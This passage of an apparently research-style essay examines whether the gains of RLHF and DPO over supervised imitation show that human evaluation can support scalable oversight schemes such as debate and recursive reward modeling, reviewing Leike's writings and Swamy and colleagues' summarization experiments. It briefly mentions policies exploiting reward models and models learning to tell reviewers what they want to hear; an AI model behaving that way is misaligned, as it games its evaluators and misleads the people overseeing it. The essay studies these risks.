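# What the sources of gains from human-feedback training imply for scalable oversight

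## Preference tuning, three oversight proposals, and the argument that links them

A large language model is first trained to predict text from a huge body of writing. This gives it broad knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions until developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. People can contribute to this stage by writing example answers for the model to imitate or by judging which of the model's own answers is better. Models that learn from these comparisons usually do better than models that only imitate. The reason matters for AI safety because several plans for supervising very capable AI systems assume that people can recognize good work they could not have produced themselves.

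### From imitation to preferences

Learning from example answers goes by the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Let $x$ stand for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model under training is the policy, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. SFT minimizes

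$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of example answers, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that precedes token $t$. Training raises the probability of each token that the demonstrator wrote, given what came before. The demonstrator may be a person or another model. The loss does not rank the examples by quality, so a model scores best by copying the source faithfully. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) draws the usual conclusion that a perfect imitator performs only as well as whoever it imitates, apart from what it gains by working faster and smoothing out human inconsistency.

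In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mostly judge answers instead of writing them. Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so that the policy's answers are sensible enough to compare.

Developers then sample two or more answers to each prompt and ask people which they prefer. From the replies they fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with weights $\phi$ that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To connect scores with choices they use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

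$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\phi$ so that the recorded choices become as likely as possible, which amounts to minimizing

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

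where $D_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the answer that the person chose and $y_l$ the one that the person rejected. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes nothing, so this loss contains no absolute standard of quality. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, points out that the chosen answer need only beat the alternatives on show, and that a model can learn from comparisons in which every answer is wrong.

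The last step needs no people. The policy produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is a set of prompts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy after SFT. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer. On answers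 very different from those, its scores no longer reflect what people want, and without the penalty the policy would find answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, pursues the same objective with no separate reward model. For a given reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The $Z$ term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

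$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO training widens the margin between chosen and rejected answers, measured against the reference policy. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no answers during training. "Preference tuning" covers both DPO and RLHF.

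### Supervising work that people cannot judge alone

Both methods pass the judges' mistakes on to the model. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that RLHF is fundamentally limited because it assumes people can evaluate the work accurately. Nobody finds every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model that learns from such reviewers might learn to tell them what they want to hear. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike showed a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can attempt rises with progress in AI, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. He expected RLHF to start failing where the lines cross.

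Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, describe scalable oversight as the problem of supervising models whose abilities may exceed those of humans. They say the problem arises in what they call fuzzy tasks, such as alignment research, diplomacy or moral philosophy. In mathematics and programming, output can often be graded easily with an answer key or a suite of tests, so more supervision is easy to add. Fuzzy tasks have no such checker. Ye and Benton also distinguish work that is too difficult for anyone to judge from work that experts can judge but that arrives faster than the few good ones can read it. The three proposals below mainly address the first problem.

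Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which an agent trained with a reward model on a simpler task helps a person evaluate the work of a more capable agent. That agent can then help evaluate the next one. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, helpers might summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the person can score the book without a full critical reading.

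In debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides which made the better case. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder than the truth to defend against a capable opponent, which would let the judge settle questions they could not settle alone.

AI-assisted evaluation is the simplest of the three proposals. A model helps a person judge a given answer, most often by writing a critique of it. Leike's usual example is a bug in a program, which is hard to find but much easier to confirm once a critic has pointed to the line. Leike, Wu and Yeh trace this work back to debate and recursive reward modeling. They hope for assistants that do all the cognitive labor of evaluation, so that people only need to communicate their preferences.

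### Four premises

RLHF and these proposals developed alongside each other. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one of the researchers behind the first RLHF project recalls planning a language-model version for the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification for the end of that year. In amplification, a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to a model. By the same account, Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 wanting to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2022, OpenAI described RLHF as insufficient for aligning artificial general intelligence but as a core building block of the proposals that might succeed.

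That is a link between tools. There is also a possible link of evidence, in which the success of preference tuning counts as a reason to expect the oversight proposals to work. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Preference tuning produces better models than imitation does.
2. It does so because people judge answers better than they can demonstrate them.
3. That advantage persists on harder tasks, or AI assistance can preserve it.
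4. So oversight built on evaluation can scale to tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided.

This argument is a reconstruction, and different people hold different parts of it. Premise (1) is the result of a comparison, and premise (2) is an explanation of that result. Premise (3) is the claim that the explanation also holds for tasks on which nobody has yet made the comparison.

In the most famous result in this area, OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, to a pretrained model 100 times larger. The fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation spent on pretraining GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. This result does not quite establish premise (1), because the larger model had received no post-training and InstructGPT was trained on human demonstrations as well as comparisons. The reported gain therefore combines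 the effects of imitation and preferences. Testing premise (1) requires comparing the preference-tuned model with the same model after SFT alone.

Lambert's textbook states premise (2) clearly. It gives as one of the "core intuitions" for why preference data works so well that people, and AI models too, find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to generate a good one. The usual comparison between SFT and preference tuning cannot confirm this intuition, because the training signal and the data change along with the human's job. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in a good answer, while preference tuning also uses information about bad answers, and RLHF adds reinforcement learning on scores for whole answers. The answers in preference data typically come from the model itself or a closely related one, which Lambert treats as important for good results, though he notes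 that the need for this is not well documented. Any of these differences might produce a gain even if people judged no better than they wrote.

### What Leike claims, and on what evidence

Leike is the person most likely to have made the whole argument, if anyone has, because he helped develop RLHF and has defended evaluation-based oversight for years. His writings contain the claim about evaluation in nearly every version, but he does not base it on the record of RLHF.

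The 2018 paper assumes that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." Leike and colleagues allow "easier" to mean less labor, fewer insights or lower computational complexity. They support the assumption with intuition, examples such as peer review, and an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this, which is essentially the conjecture P ≠ NP. The analogy is limited because it assumes a fast checking procedure that never errs, and a person judging the quality of an essay has no such procedure. Leike and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions. A yes-or-no question is as hard to grade as to answer, although they suggest that evaluation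 becomes easier than answering again if the user also asks for an explanation.

Some results from learning from human preferences existed by then, chiefly on Atari games. Leike and colleagues cite them as a sign that agents can be kept from exploiting flaws in a learned reward, rather than as evidence that evaluation is easy. They argue that if evaluation is easier than producing behavior, reward modeling lets a user train agents on tasks that the user cannot do, and repeating the process reaches more general tasks. In the four-premise argument, the success of the training is instead the evidence for the ease of evaluation.

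By the end of 2022 there was much more success to cite. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) lists five reasons for optimism, with separate headings for the results of RLHF and the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. On RLHF, he reports that InstructGPT needed only about 50,000 comparisons, and takes this as evidence that aligning language models is easier than he had expected. On evaluation, he returns to complexity theory and adds everyday examples: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in a fraction of the time the work takes.

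His most quantitative case is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how reliable the reviewers are, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions at random would agree five times in eight. Committees can also agree and be wrong, which Leike partly concedes when he limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS will accept. He also lists exceptions to the principle: it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given squiggle is your signature, and adversarial work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

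In the same essay, Leike writes that the principle underlies recursive reward modeling "and to some extent debate", because it would give assisted humans an advantage over similarly smart AI generators. Premise (2) compares a person's judging with the same person's writing, while Leike's claim compares an assisted person's judging with a machine's writing. Premise (2) could hold even if assisted humans had no advantage over the machine.

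Leike repeated the claim in a July 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, and called the principle the core of a lot of scalable oversight ideas. He again gave the surprising success of RLHF and the ease of evaluation as separate reasons for optimism. He also said that RLHF itself will not scale, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing.

He came closest to the linking argument in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he described training an automated alignment researcher through increasing levels of capability. Human demonstrations reach one level, and human evaluation should reach a higher one because evaluation is easier than generation. AI assistants and other methods could raise it further. This resembles premises (2) to (4), but he presented it as a plan for a future system and did not cite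 the past success of preference tuning to support it.

The same talk contains a reason to doubt the extrapolation. Leike described experiments at OpenAI in which researchers trained a small model on half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model outperformed the small one on a range of language tasks, but barely did so on reward modeling, the task of predicting which response is better. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale once people are less capable than the models they supervise, though he cautioned that people differ from small models. He said that, for now, people can usually tell whether a chatbot's responses are good. So even if human judgment explains the gains so far, those gains were made under conditions that premise (3) assumes will change.

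In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with available labels do not benefit from reasoning, which would make them poor tests of scalable oversight techniques. He did not restate the principle, and he was optimistic because of other results, mainly the success of simple interventions on production models.

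### If the judging advantage is not the cause

What remains of premises (3) and (4), then, if premise (2) is false or only partly true?

Losing premise (2) would not show that people lack a judging advantage. They might have one that contributed little to the gains because something else in the training did most of the work. The loss would fall on the evidence. Let $A$ be the claim that people judge better than they demonstrate on today's tasks, and $G$ the observed gain of preference tuning over imitation. Observing $G$ multiplies the odds on $A$ by

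$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(G \mid \text{not } A)}$$

Suppose that $G$ has a 95% chance if $A$ holds, and that someone starts at even odds on $A$. If the optimization and the data would produce a gain 20% of the time without a judging advantage, that person should move to 83% on $A$. If they would produce one 80% of the time, the person should move only to 54%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the gain is weaker evidence about human judgment when rival explanations account for it well.

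Even if we are confident in $A$, that confidence covers tasks that people can already judge. Leike's case for evaluation-based oversight never relied on premise (2), so losing that premise would weaken it less than it would weaken the four-premise argument. His case would still need separate evidence that the advantage exists on the fuzzy tasks that matter, and that it holds up when the work is produced by a machine trained to win the judge's approval.

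## Three different gaps between judging and producing

"Judging is easier than producing" can be a claim about a person, a network still learning, or a finished model. Researchers often defend all three claims with the same analogy to P ≠ NP, so it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### A person, a learner and a finished model

A person has a human judging advantage on a task if they can recognize better answers than they can write. Naming a café is probably such a task, since most people find it easier to pick a good name from a list of twenty than to invent one.

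The learner's gap exists when a network can learn a rule for scoring answers from its data more easily than it can learn the behavior that scores best under that rule. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze. A network can learn to score routes from some examples in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats one that doesn't, but to learn to walk the maze it needs data that show the best direction at every cell. A person who can check a route through a small maze can usually draw one too, so this gap can exist without a human judging advantage. It can also exist for an untrained network that can neither check routes nor find them.

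The model's own gap is how much better a model checks answers than it produces them. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 70% of the time and Sydney the other 30%, but is right 99% of the time when asked whether a given answer is correct. It could then improve without further help from people by sampling several answers and checking each one. People have no such gap in this example, because a person who knows the capital can name it as easily as confirm it. There is also little or no learner's gap, because the answer is one word long, and a network that can score every candidate word has almost nothing left to learn before it can produce the best one.

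The café name is also short, so the learner's gap is small there. If a model rates names exactly in proportion to how often it would suggest them, it has no gap of its own, and only people's advantage in judging names over producing them remains.

Most real tasks probably involve a mixture of these gaps. Swamy and colleagues found signs of a gap between a model's own judging and producing in summarization. When they used the scores implied by a DPO-trained model to select among that model's own summaries, the selected summaries were better than its usual output. Selecting with a separate reward model gave even better summaries.

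Scalable oversight needs a judge who can tell good work from bad. A learner's gap between judging and producing does not provide that judge, because it only affects how efficiently a network can learn from verdicts someone has already given.

### Two comparisons that look alike

When an experiment compares preferences with demonstrations, people judge answers in one arm and write them in the other. When it compares online reinforcement learning with offline fitting, both arms use the same human judgments, whether perceptive or careless, and differ only in what the developers do with them. So only the first kind of experiment can show that people judge answers better than they write them, and even there a gain may have other causes, such as preference labels being cheaper to collect.

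A study that compares SFT with DPO does not always compare demonstrations with preferences. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) tests the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, using a dataset of people's choices between images. The paper concludes that SFT trails preference optimization, but offline SFT beat offline DPO on four of five metrics, by as much as 13 percentage points in win rate against the original model. Online DPO did better than offline DPO. The SFT model imitated images that people had chosen, not images drawn as demonstrations, so both arms depended on human judgment.

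### Why online and offline training should agree

Swamy and colleagues study online against offline training on the same preferences. They start from a puzzle. The reward model learns everything it knows about people's preferences from the comparisons and from the model it starts as, and offline DPO has access to both. Let $h$ stand for people's preferences and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leaving aside what the shared starting model already contains, the data-processing inequality gives

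$$I(h;\, r_\phi) \;\le\; I(h;\, D_{\text{pref}})$$

Fitting a reward model can lose information about people's preferences, but it cannot add any. Sampling new answers adds none either, because the reward model labels them instead of a person. Yet online methods have beaten offline ones in a series of academic and industrial comparisons.

The usual explanations for the value of interaction do not easily apply to language models. In robotics, a learner that acts can find out how to recover from its own mistakes, but a language model normally cannot delete a token it has written. The classical theory also assumes that reward functions come from a smaller and simpler family than policies, but developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

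Swamy and colleagues make the puzzle exact with a theorem. Any policy can double as a reward model if we let the score of an answer be its log-probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the network can represent, and $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ the set of scoring functions that come from them in this way. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of scoring functions a separate reward model can represent. The theorem assumes that the two sets of scoring functions are equal, $\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}(\Pi)$.

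Offline training searches $\Pi$ for the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores make the recorded choices most likely under the Bradley–Terry model. Reward-model training searches $\mathcal{R}$ by the same criterion. Since both searches cover the same functions, they find the same best fit, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well on $\hat r$. In the simplest version of the theorem, an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers, replaces the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The best policy is then $e^{\hat r}/Z$, the form used to derive DPO with $\beta = 1$ and no $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Since $e^{\hat r} = \hat\pi$ and the probabilities in $\hat\pi$ sum to one, $Z = 1$ and the best policy is $\hat\pi$, which offline training had already found more directly.

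A second version restores the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO coincide, assuming also that the network can represent the best-fitting policies. Both results assume perfect optimization but hold regardless of which answers the dataset covers.

There is a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN, a self-play method from 2024, trains a model to prefer the demonstrator's answers to its own samples. With a linear form of the loss, the term for the model's own samples vanishes on average, because

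$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

What remains is the ordinary SFT update. This result does not require matching families of reward models and policies.

### The summarization experiments

If the theorem described practice, an experiment that closely matched its conditions would find no gap. Swamy and colleagues tried to build such an experiment by training Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarize forum posts. Both arms started from the same SFT model and learned from the same roughly 93,000 human comparisons. The reward model was the same network with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single score.

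Both arms also used the DPO loss. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. The researchers sampled these summaries once, before training, and did not refresh them as the policy changed, so this is a mild form of online training. GPT-4o then judged how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person.

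The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as Swamy et al. (2026). The conference submission of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
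| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT model beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes, with the same number of training steps. With 600 test posts, sampling error for a single run is about two points, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ordering of the two online variants at the larger size could be. In the 2025 version, the researchers also checked whether the gain from online training was only an artifact of using GPT-4o as the evaluator. They computed the training objective directly, without an evaluator, and a round of online training still improved on offline DPO.

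They then considered several explanations for the gap.

One explanation was computational. Redundant examples can make a problem easier to solve even if they add no information, much as extra filled-in squares help with a Sudoku that already has a unique solution. If the online samples work this way, adding more should help further. Adding posts from the SFT data nearly tripled the training set, but the win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one.

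Another possibility was that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The test used a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model generated every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8, and a round of online DPO raised this to 65.2, so narrowing the data did not remove the benefit of online training.

In this experiment, online DPO starting from the SFT model reached only 58.8, two points above offline DPO, whereas the original gap was more than six points. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the reward model was relabeling the same kind of samples that GPT-4o had already labeled. But we would also expect the gap to shrink if much of it had come from which model wrote the answers, since the offline arm now also had answers from its own starting policy. Swamy and colleagues object to that explanation mainly on theoretical grounds,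 because they do not see how samples with no new human labels could help. Their objection rules out new information about preferences, but training on fresh samples might still make better use of the existing information.

They doubted that weaker control over drift from the reference policy could explain everything, partly because both arms used the same regularizer. They also found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out human choices better than models whose scores came from token probabilities. For the smaller network, the average likelihood was 0.593 for the ordinary reward model, 0.567 for token-based scores without a reference policy, and 0.526 for DPO. A better reward model might well produce a better policy, but this doesn't explain why networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

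### Simple scoring rules and complicated policies

Their own explanation is a learner's gap, meaning that judging can be easier to learn than producing. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. If the rule for scoring summaries is simpler than the policy for writing them, the reward model can approximate the rule well from limited data. Reinforcement learning then uses that approximation to train a policy.

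The best policy for a given score can be more complicated than the score itself because of what it has to anticipate. With the same entropy bonus as before, its probability for the next token is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto \sum_{y' \text{ starting with } (y_{<t},\,y_t)} e^{r(x,y')}$$

A reward model scores a finished summary, whereas a policy choosing the next token must account for every way the summary might continue. DPO must fit the policy's token probabilities directly from the comparisons, while online training first learns the reward $r$ and then uses computation to derive the policy. A reward model and a policy can express the same preferences and still need different amounts of data to learn.

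A further theorem describes the whole procedure. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple reward models, and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the policies that are optimal for them. If the reinforcement-learning step is exact, RLHF with a reward model from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ returns the policy in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ that best fits the comparisons, whereas offline training has to search all of $\Pi$. This resolves the information puzzle consistently with the data-processing inequality, because the learner has fewer policies to distinguish but gains no new information. Restricting the search helps only if the true scoring rule is simple or close to it.

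To check this for summarization, Swamy and colleagues used reward models of three sizes, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The reward model's size barely affected the quality of the chosen summary, while a larger policy produced better summaries. They conclude that a small network is enough for scoring. That seems reasonable, although noise in the human labels could also keep a larger reward model from showing any benefit.

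The more interesting tests are two tasks on which their explanation implies that the gap should disappear. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries. Such short outputs need little planning, so a policy that writes good summaries should be about as simple as a function that scores them. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the preferences and the reference summaries. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9, and a round of online DPO then raised it to 23.2. The same step had added almost ten points on full-length summaries for a model of this size.

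In the second test, the researchers made the scoring rule harder instead. They labeled summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a reference summary in the same order, and hid the reference from the models. To predict these scores accurately, a reward model would in effect have to encode the reference summary for every post, and a model that encoded it could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and adding a round of online DPO gave 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

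I would not treat either test as decisive, but both outcomes were predictions that could have failed.

 

Both changes altered more than the balance of complexity. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and explanations based on coverage also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model lacks the information that determines its labels, and training on a poor reward model's scores should not help under any explanation.

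The 2025 version includes another test, which the conference submission omits. Swamy and colleagues trained both arms on shrinking fractions of the preference data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 win-rate points, compared with six in the conference submission's main results. If the gap comes from data efficiency, it should eventually close as data accumulate, because enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. The researchers infer that summarization needs much more data than they had. They may be right, but a gap that stays constant across the tested range does little to distinguish their explanation from others.

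The evidence also comes mainly from one task, with policies of mostly 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the alternatives. They expect a wider gap on tasks that need longer planning, such as work by AI agents, but did not test this.

### Support and challenges from other studies

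The advantage of online training seems fairly robust. *Reinforcement Learning*, on the DAIR.AI Academy site, summarizes experiments on math problems with checkable answers and on instruction-following tasks without checkable answers. Online and semi-online methods performed about equally well, and all strongly outperformed offline training. This supports the observation that Swamy and colleagues set out to explain, but does not test their explanation.

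*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports a learner's gap more directly. In its experiments, researchers trained reward models and DPO models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer. As the amount of data fell, the reward models came to outperform the scoring rule that DPO learns implicitly. The study also found that RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model could represent the true preferences but the policy class was restricted, and worse when the reward model was the weaker part. Using a separate reward model therefore helps only when that model is good enough.

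Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of the explanation. They agree that scores derived from a policy's token probabilities generalize worse than ordinary reward models. But they present evidence against the idea that this happens because a single model has to serve as both verifier and generator on tasks where generation is harder. In their account, seemingly minor design choices can have large effects on generalization. If so, the better held-out predictions of ordinary reward models are weak evidence that scoring summaries is simpler than writing them. The tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L do not depend on this point.

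Regularization also remains a possible explanation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that offline methods regularize badly because they use only off-policy data, and can raise the probability of answers that have no preference data. This weakens one of Swamy and colleagues' arguments, which is that both of their arms used the same regularizer, because the same formula can restrain a policy differently when applied to different data.

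*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) goes further and questions whether online data is needed at all. It modifies DPO and related objectives to mimic distortions in how people perceive probability, and reports that the modified versions, trained on offline data, can match their online counterparts while running up to six times faster. Swamy and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to restrict the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards except by training a reward model and optimizing against it. If the *Humanline* result holds up for DPO on tasks like summarization, either there is another way to do this or the restriction matters less than they thought. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argues that the gains come from on-policy sampling and actively suppressing bad answers.

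### What this leaves open about human judgment

Based on this evidence, I think a learner's gap probably contributes to the advantage of online training, at least when data are scarce, but how much it contributes is unsettled.

 

Whatever that share is, it isn't evidence for or against people being better at judging summaries than at writing them, because both arms of the main experiment used the same human comparisons. Online training could have made better use of those labels even if the judges had no such advantage. In the experiment with GPT-4o's labels, for example, online training added more than eight points without any human comparisons.

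Swamy and colleagues advise developers to use limited preference data to train verifiers rather than generators. Their advice is about which network to fit to the comparisons, not whether people should make comparisons or write demonstrations.

A learner's gap does add a rival explanation for any gain of RLHF over SFT, because only RLHF passes through a reward model.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward model from demonstrations and then trains a policy against it, can separate this effect from a human judging advantage. Swamy and colleagues cite studies in which it beat plain imitation without human comparisons. A cleaner test of the human judging advantage would have the same people write answers for one arm and compare answers for the other, then train both arms through a reward model with the same reinforcement learning.

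## Gains from the way the training optimizes

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways that do not depend on how well anyone judges. It trains the model on answers the model has just produced, which is called on-policy sampling. It also lowers the probability of answers that score badly, an effect called negative gradient because the update multiplies the direction that would make an answer more likely by a negative number. If these two features explain most of the gain over SFT, preference tuning could have succeeded even if judges were no better at evaluating answers than at writing them.

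### A model with three possible answers

Suppose that a model has only three answers to a prompt. It gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Its most likely answer is therefore its worst, and its average reward is 0.25. The network controls the probabilities through logits, one number $z_i$ for each answer:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Policy-gradient algorithms, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers usually apply to language models, change each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward $\bar r$:

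$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This gives an expected step of (−0.15, 0.075, 0.075). The worst answer loses ground and both of the others gain.

A real algorithm cannot list every possible answer, so it estimates this step from samples. When it draws answer $k$, it moves the logits by $(r_k - \bar r)(e_k - p)$, where $e_k$ has a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

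| Answer drawn | Chance | Reward minus average | Change to the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.6 | −0.25 | (−0.100, +0.075, +0.025) |
| Middle | 0.3 | +0.25 | (−0.150, +0.175, −0.025) |
| Best | 0.1 | +0.75 | (−0.450, −0.225, +0.675) |

The rows, weighted by their probabilities, add up to the expected step. The first row shows a negative gradient, where the model learns only from a bad answer. The logits of the two alternatives rise in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them.

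Now suppose that a demonstrator writes the middle answer and SFT imitates it. The step is $e_2 - p$ = (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), which lowers the best answer's logit. After one step of size 1, imitation has raised the average reward to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the policy gradient. But it has also lowered the best answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.09, whereas the policy gradient raises it to 0.11. With repeated imitation, the model ends up always giving the middle answer, for a reward of 0.5. The policy gradient ends with the best answer, because the middle one starts to lose probability once the average reward passes 0.5.

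This comparison still depends on the judge. The rewards rank the best answer above the middle one, so if the demonstrator also supplied the rewards, that person has a human judging advantage. If the judge reversed the ranking, scoring the answers 1, 0.5 and 0, every sign in the expected step would flip. Optimization affects how well a ranking turns into a better model, but the ranking sets the direction of the step, so the contributions of optimization and judging are not fully separable.

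To remove the judging advantage, suppose that the judge can write the middle answer but cannot tell it from the best one, and so can only reject the worst. If the model keeps sampling, drops what the judge rejects and trains on the rest, it ends with probabilities (0, 0.75, 0.25) and an average reward of 0.625. Imitating the judge's own writing would have given 0.5. On-policy training did better because it preserved a good answer that the model already gave occasionally, which imitation would have erased. But it can also preserve a bad answer that the judge cannot distinguish from the middle one. If the third answer had been worth 0.2, the model would have ended at about 0.43, below imitation.

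### Changing the optimizer while the preferences stay fixed

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined on-policy sampling and negative gradients separately. Its on-policy runs with learned rewards used no new preference labels, like the summarization experiments of Swamy and colleagues.

The three-answer model shows why fresh samples can still help. Suppose an accurate judge picks the better of two sampled answers, and the model imitates the winners. Its probabilities move to (0.36, 0.45, 0.19), which gives an average value of about 0.42, and more training on the same winners doesn't raise it. If the model then samples from its new probabilities and repeats the procedure with an equally skilled judge, the average rises to 0.61.

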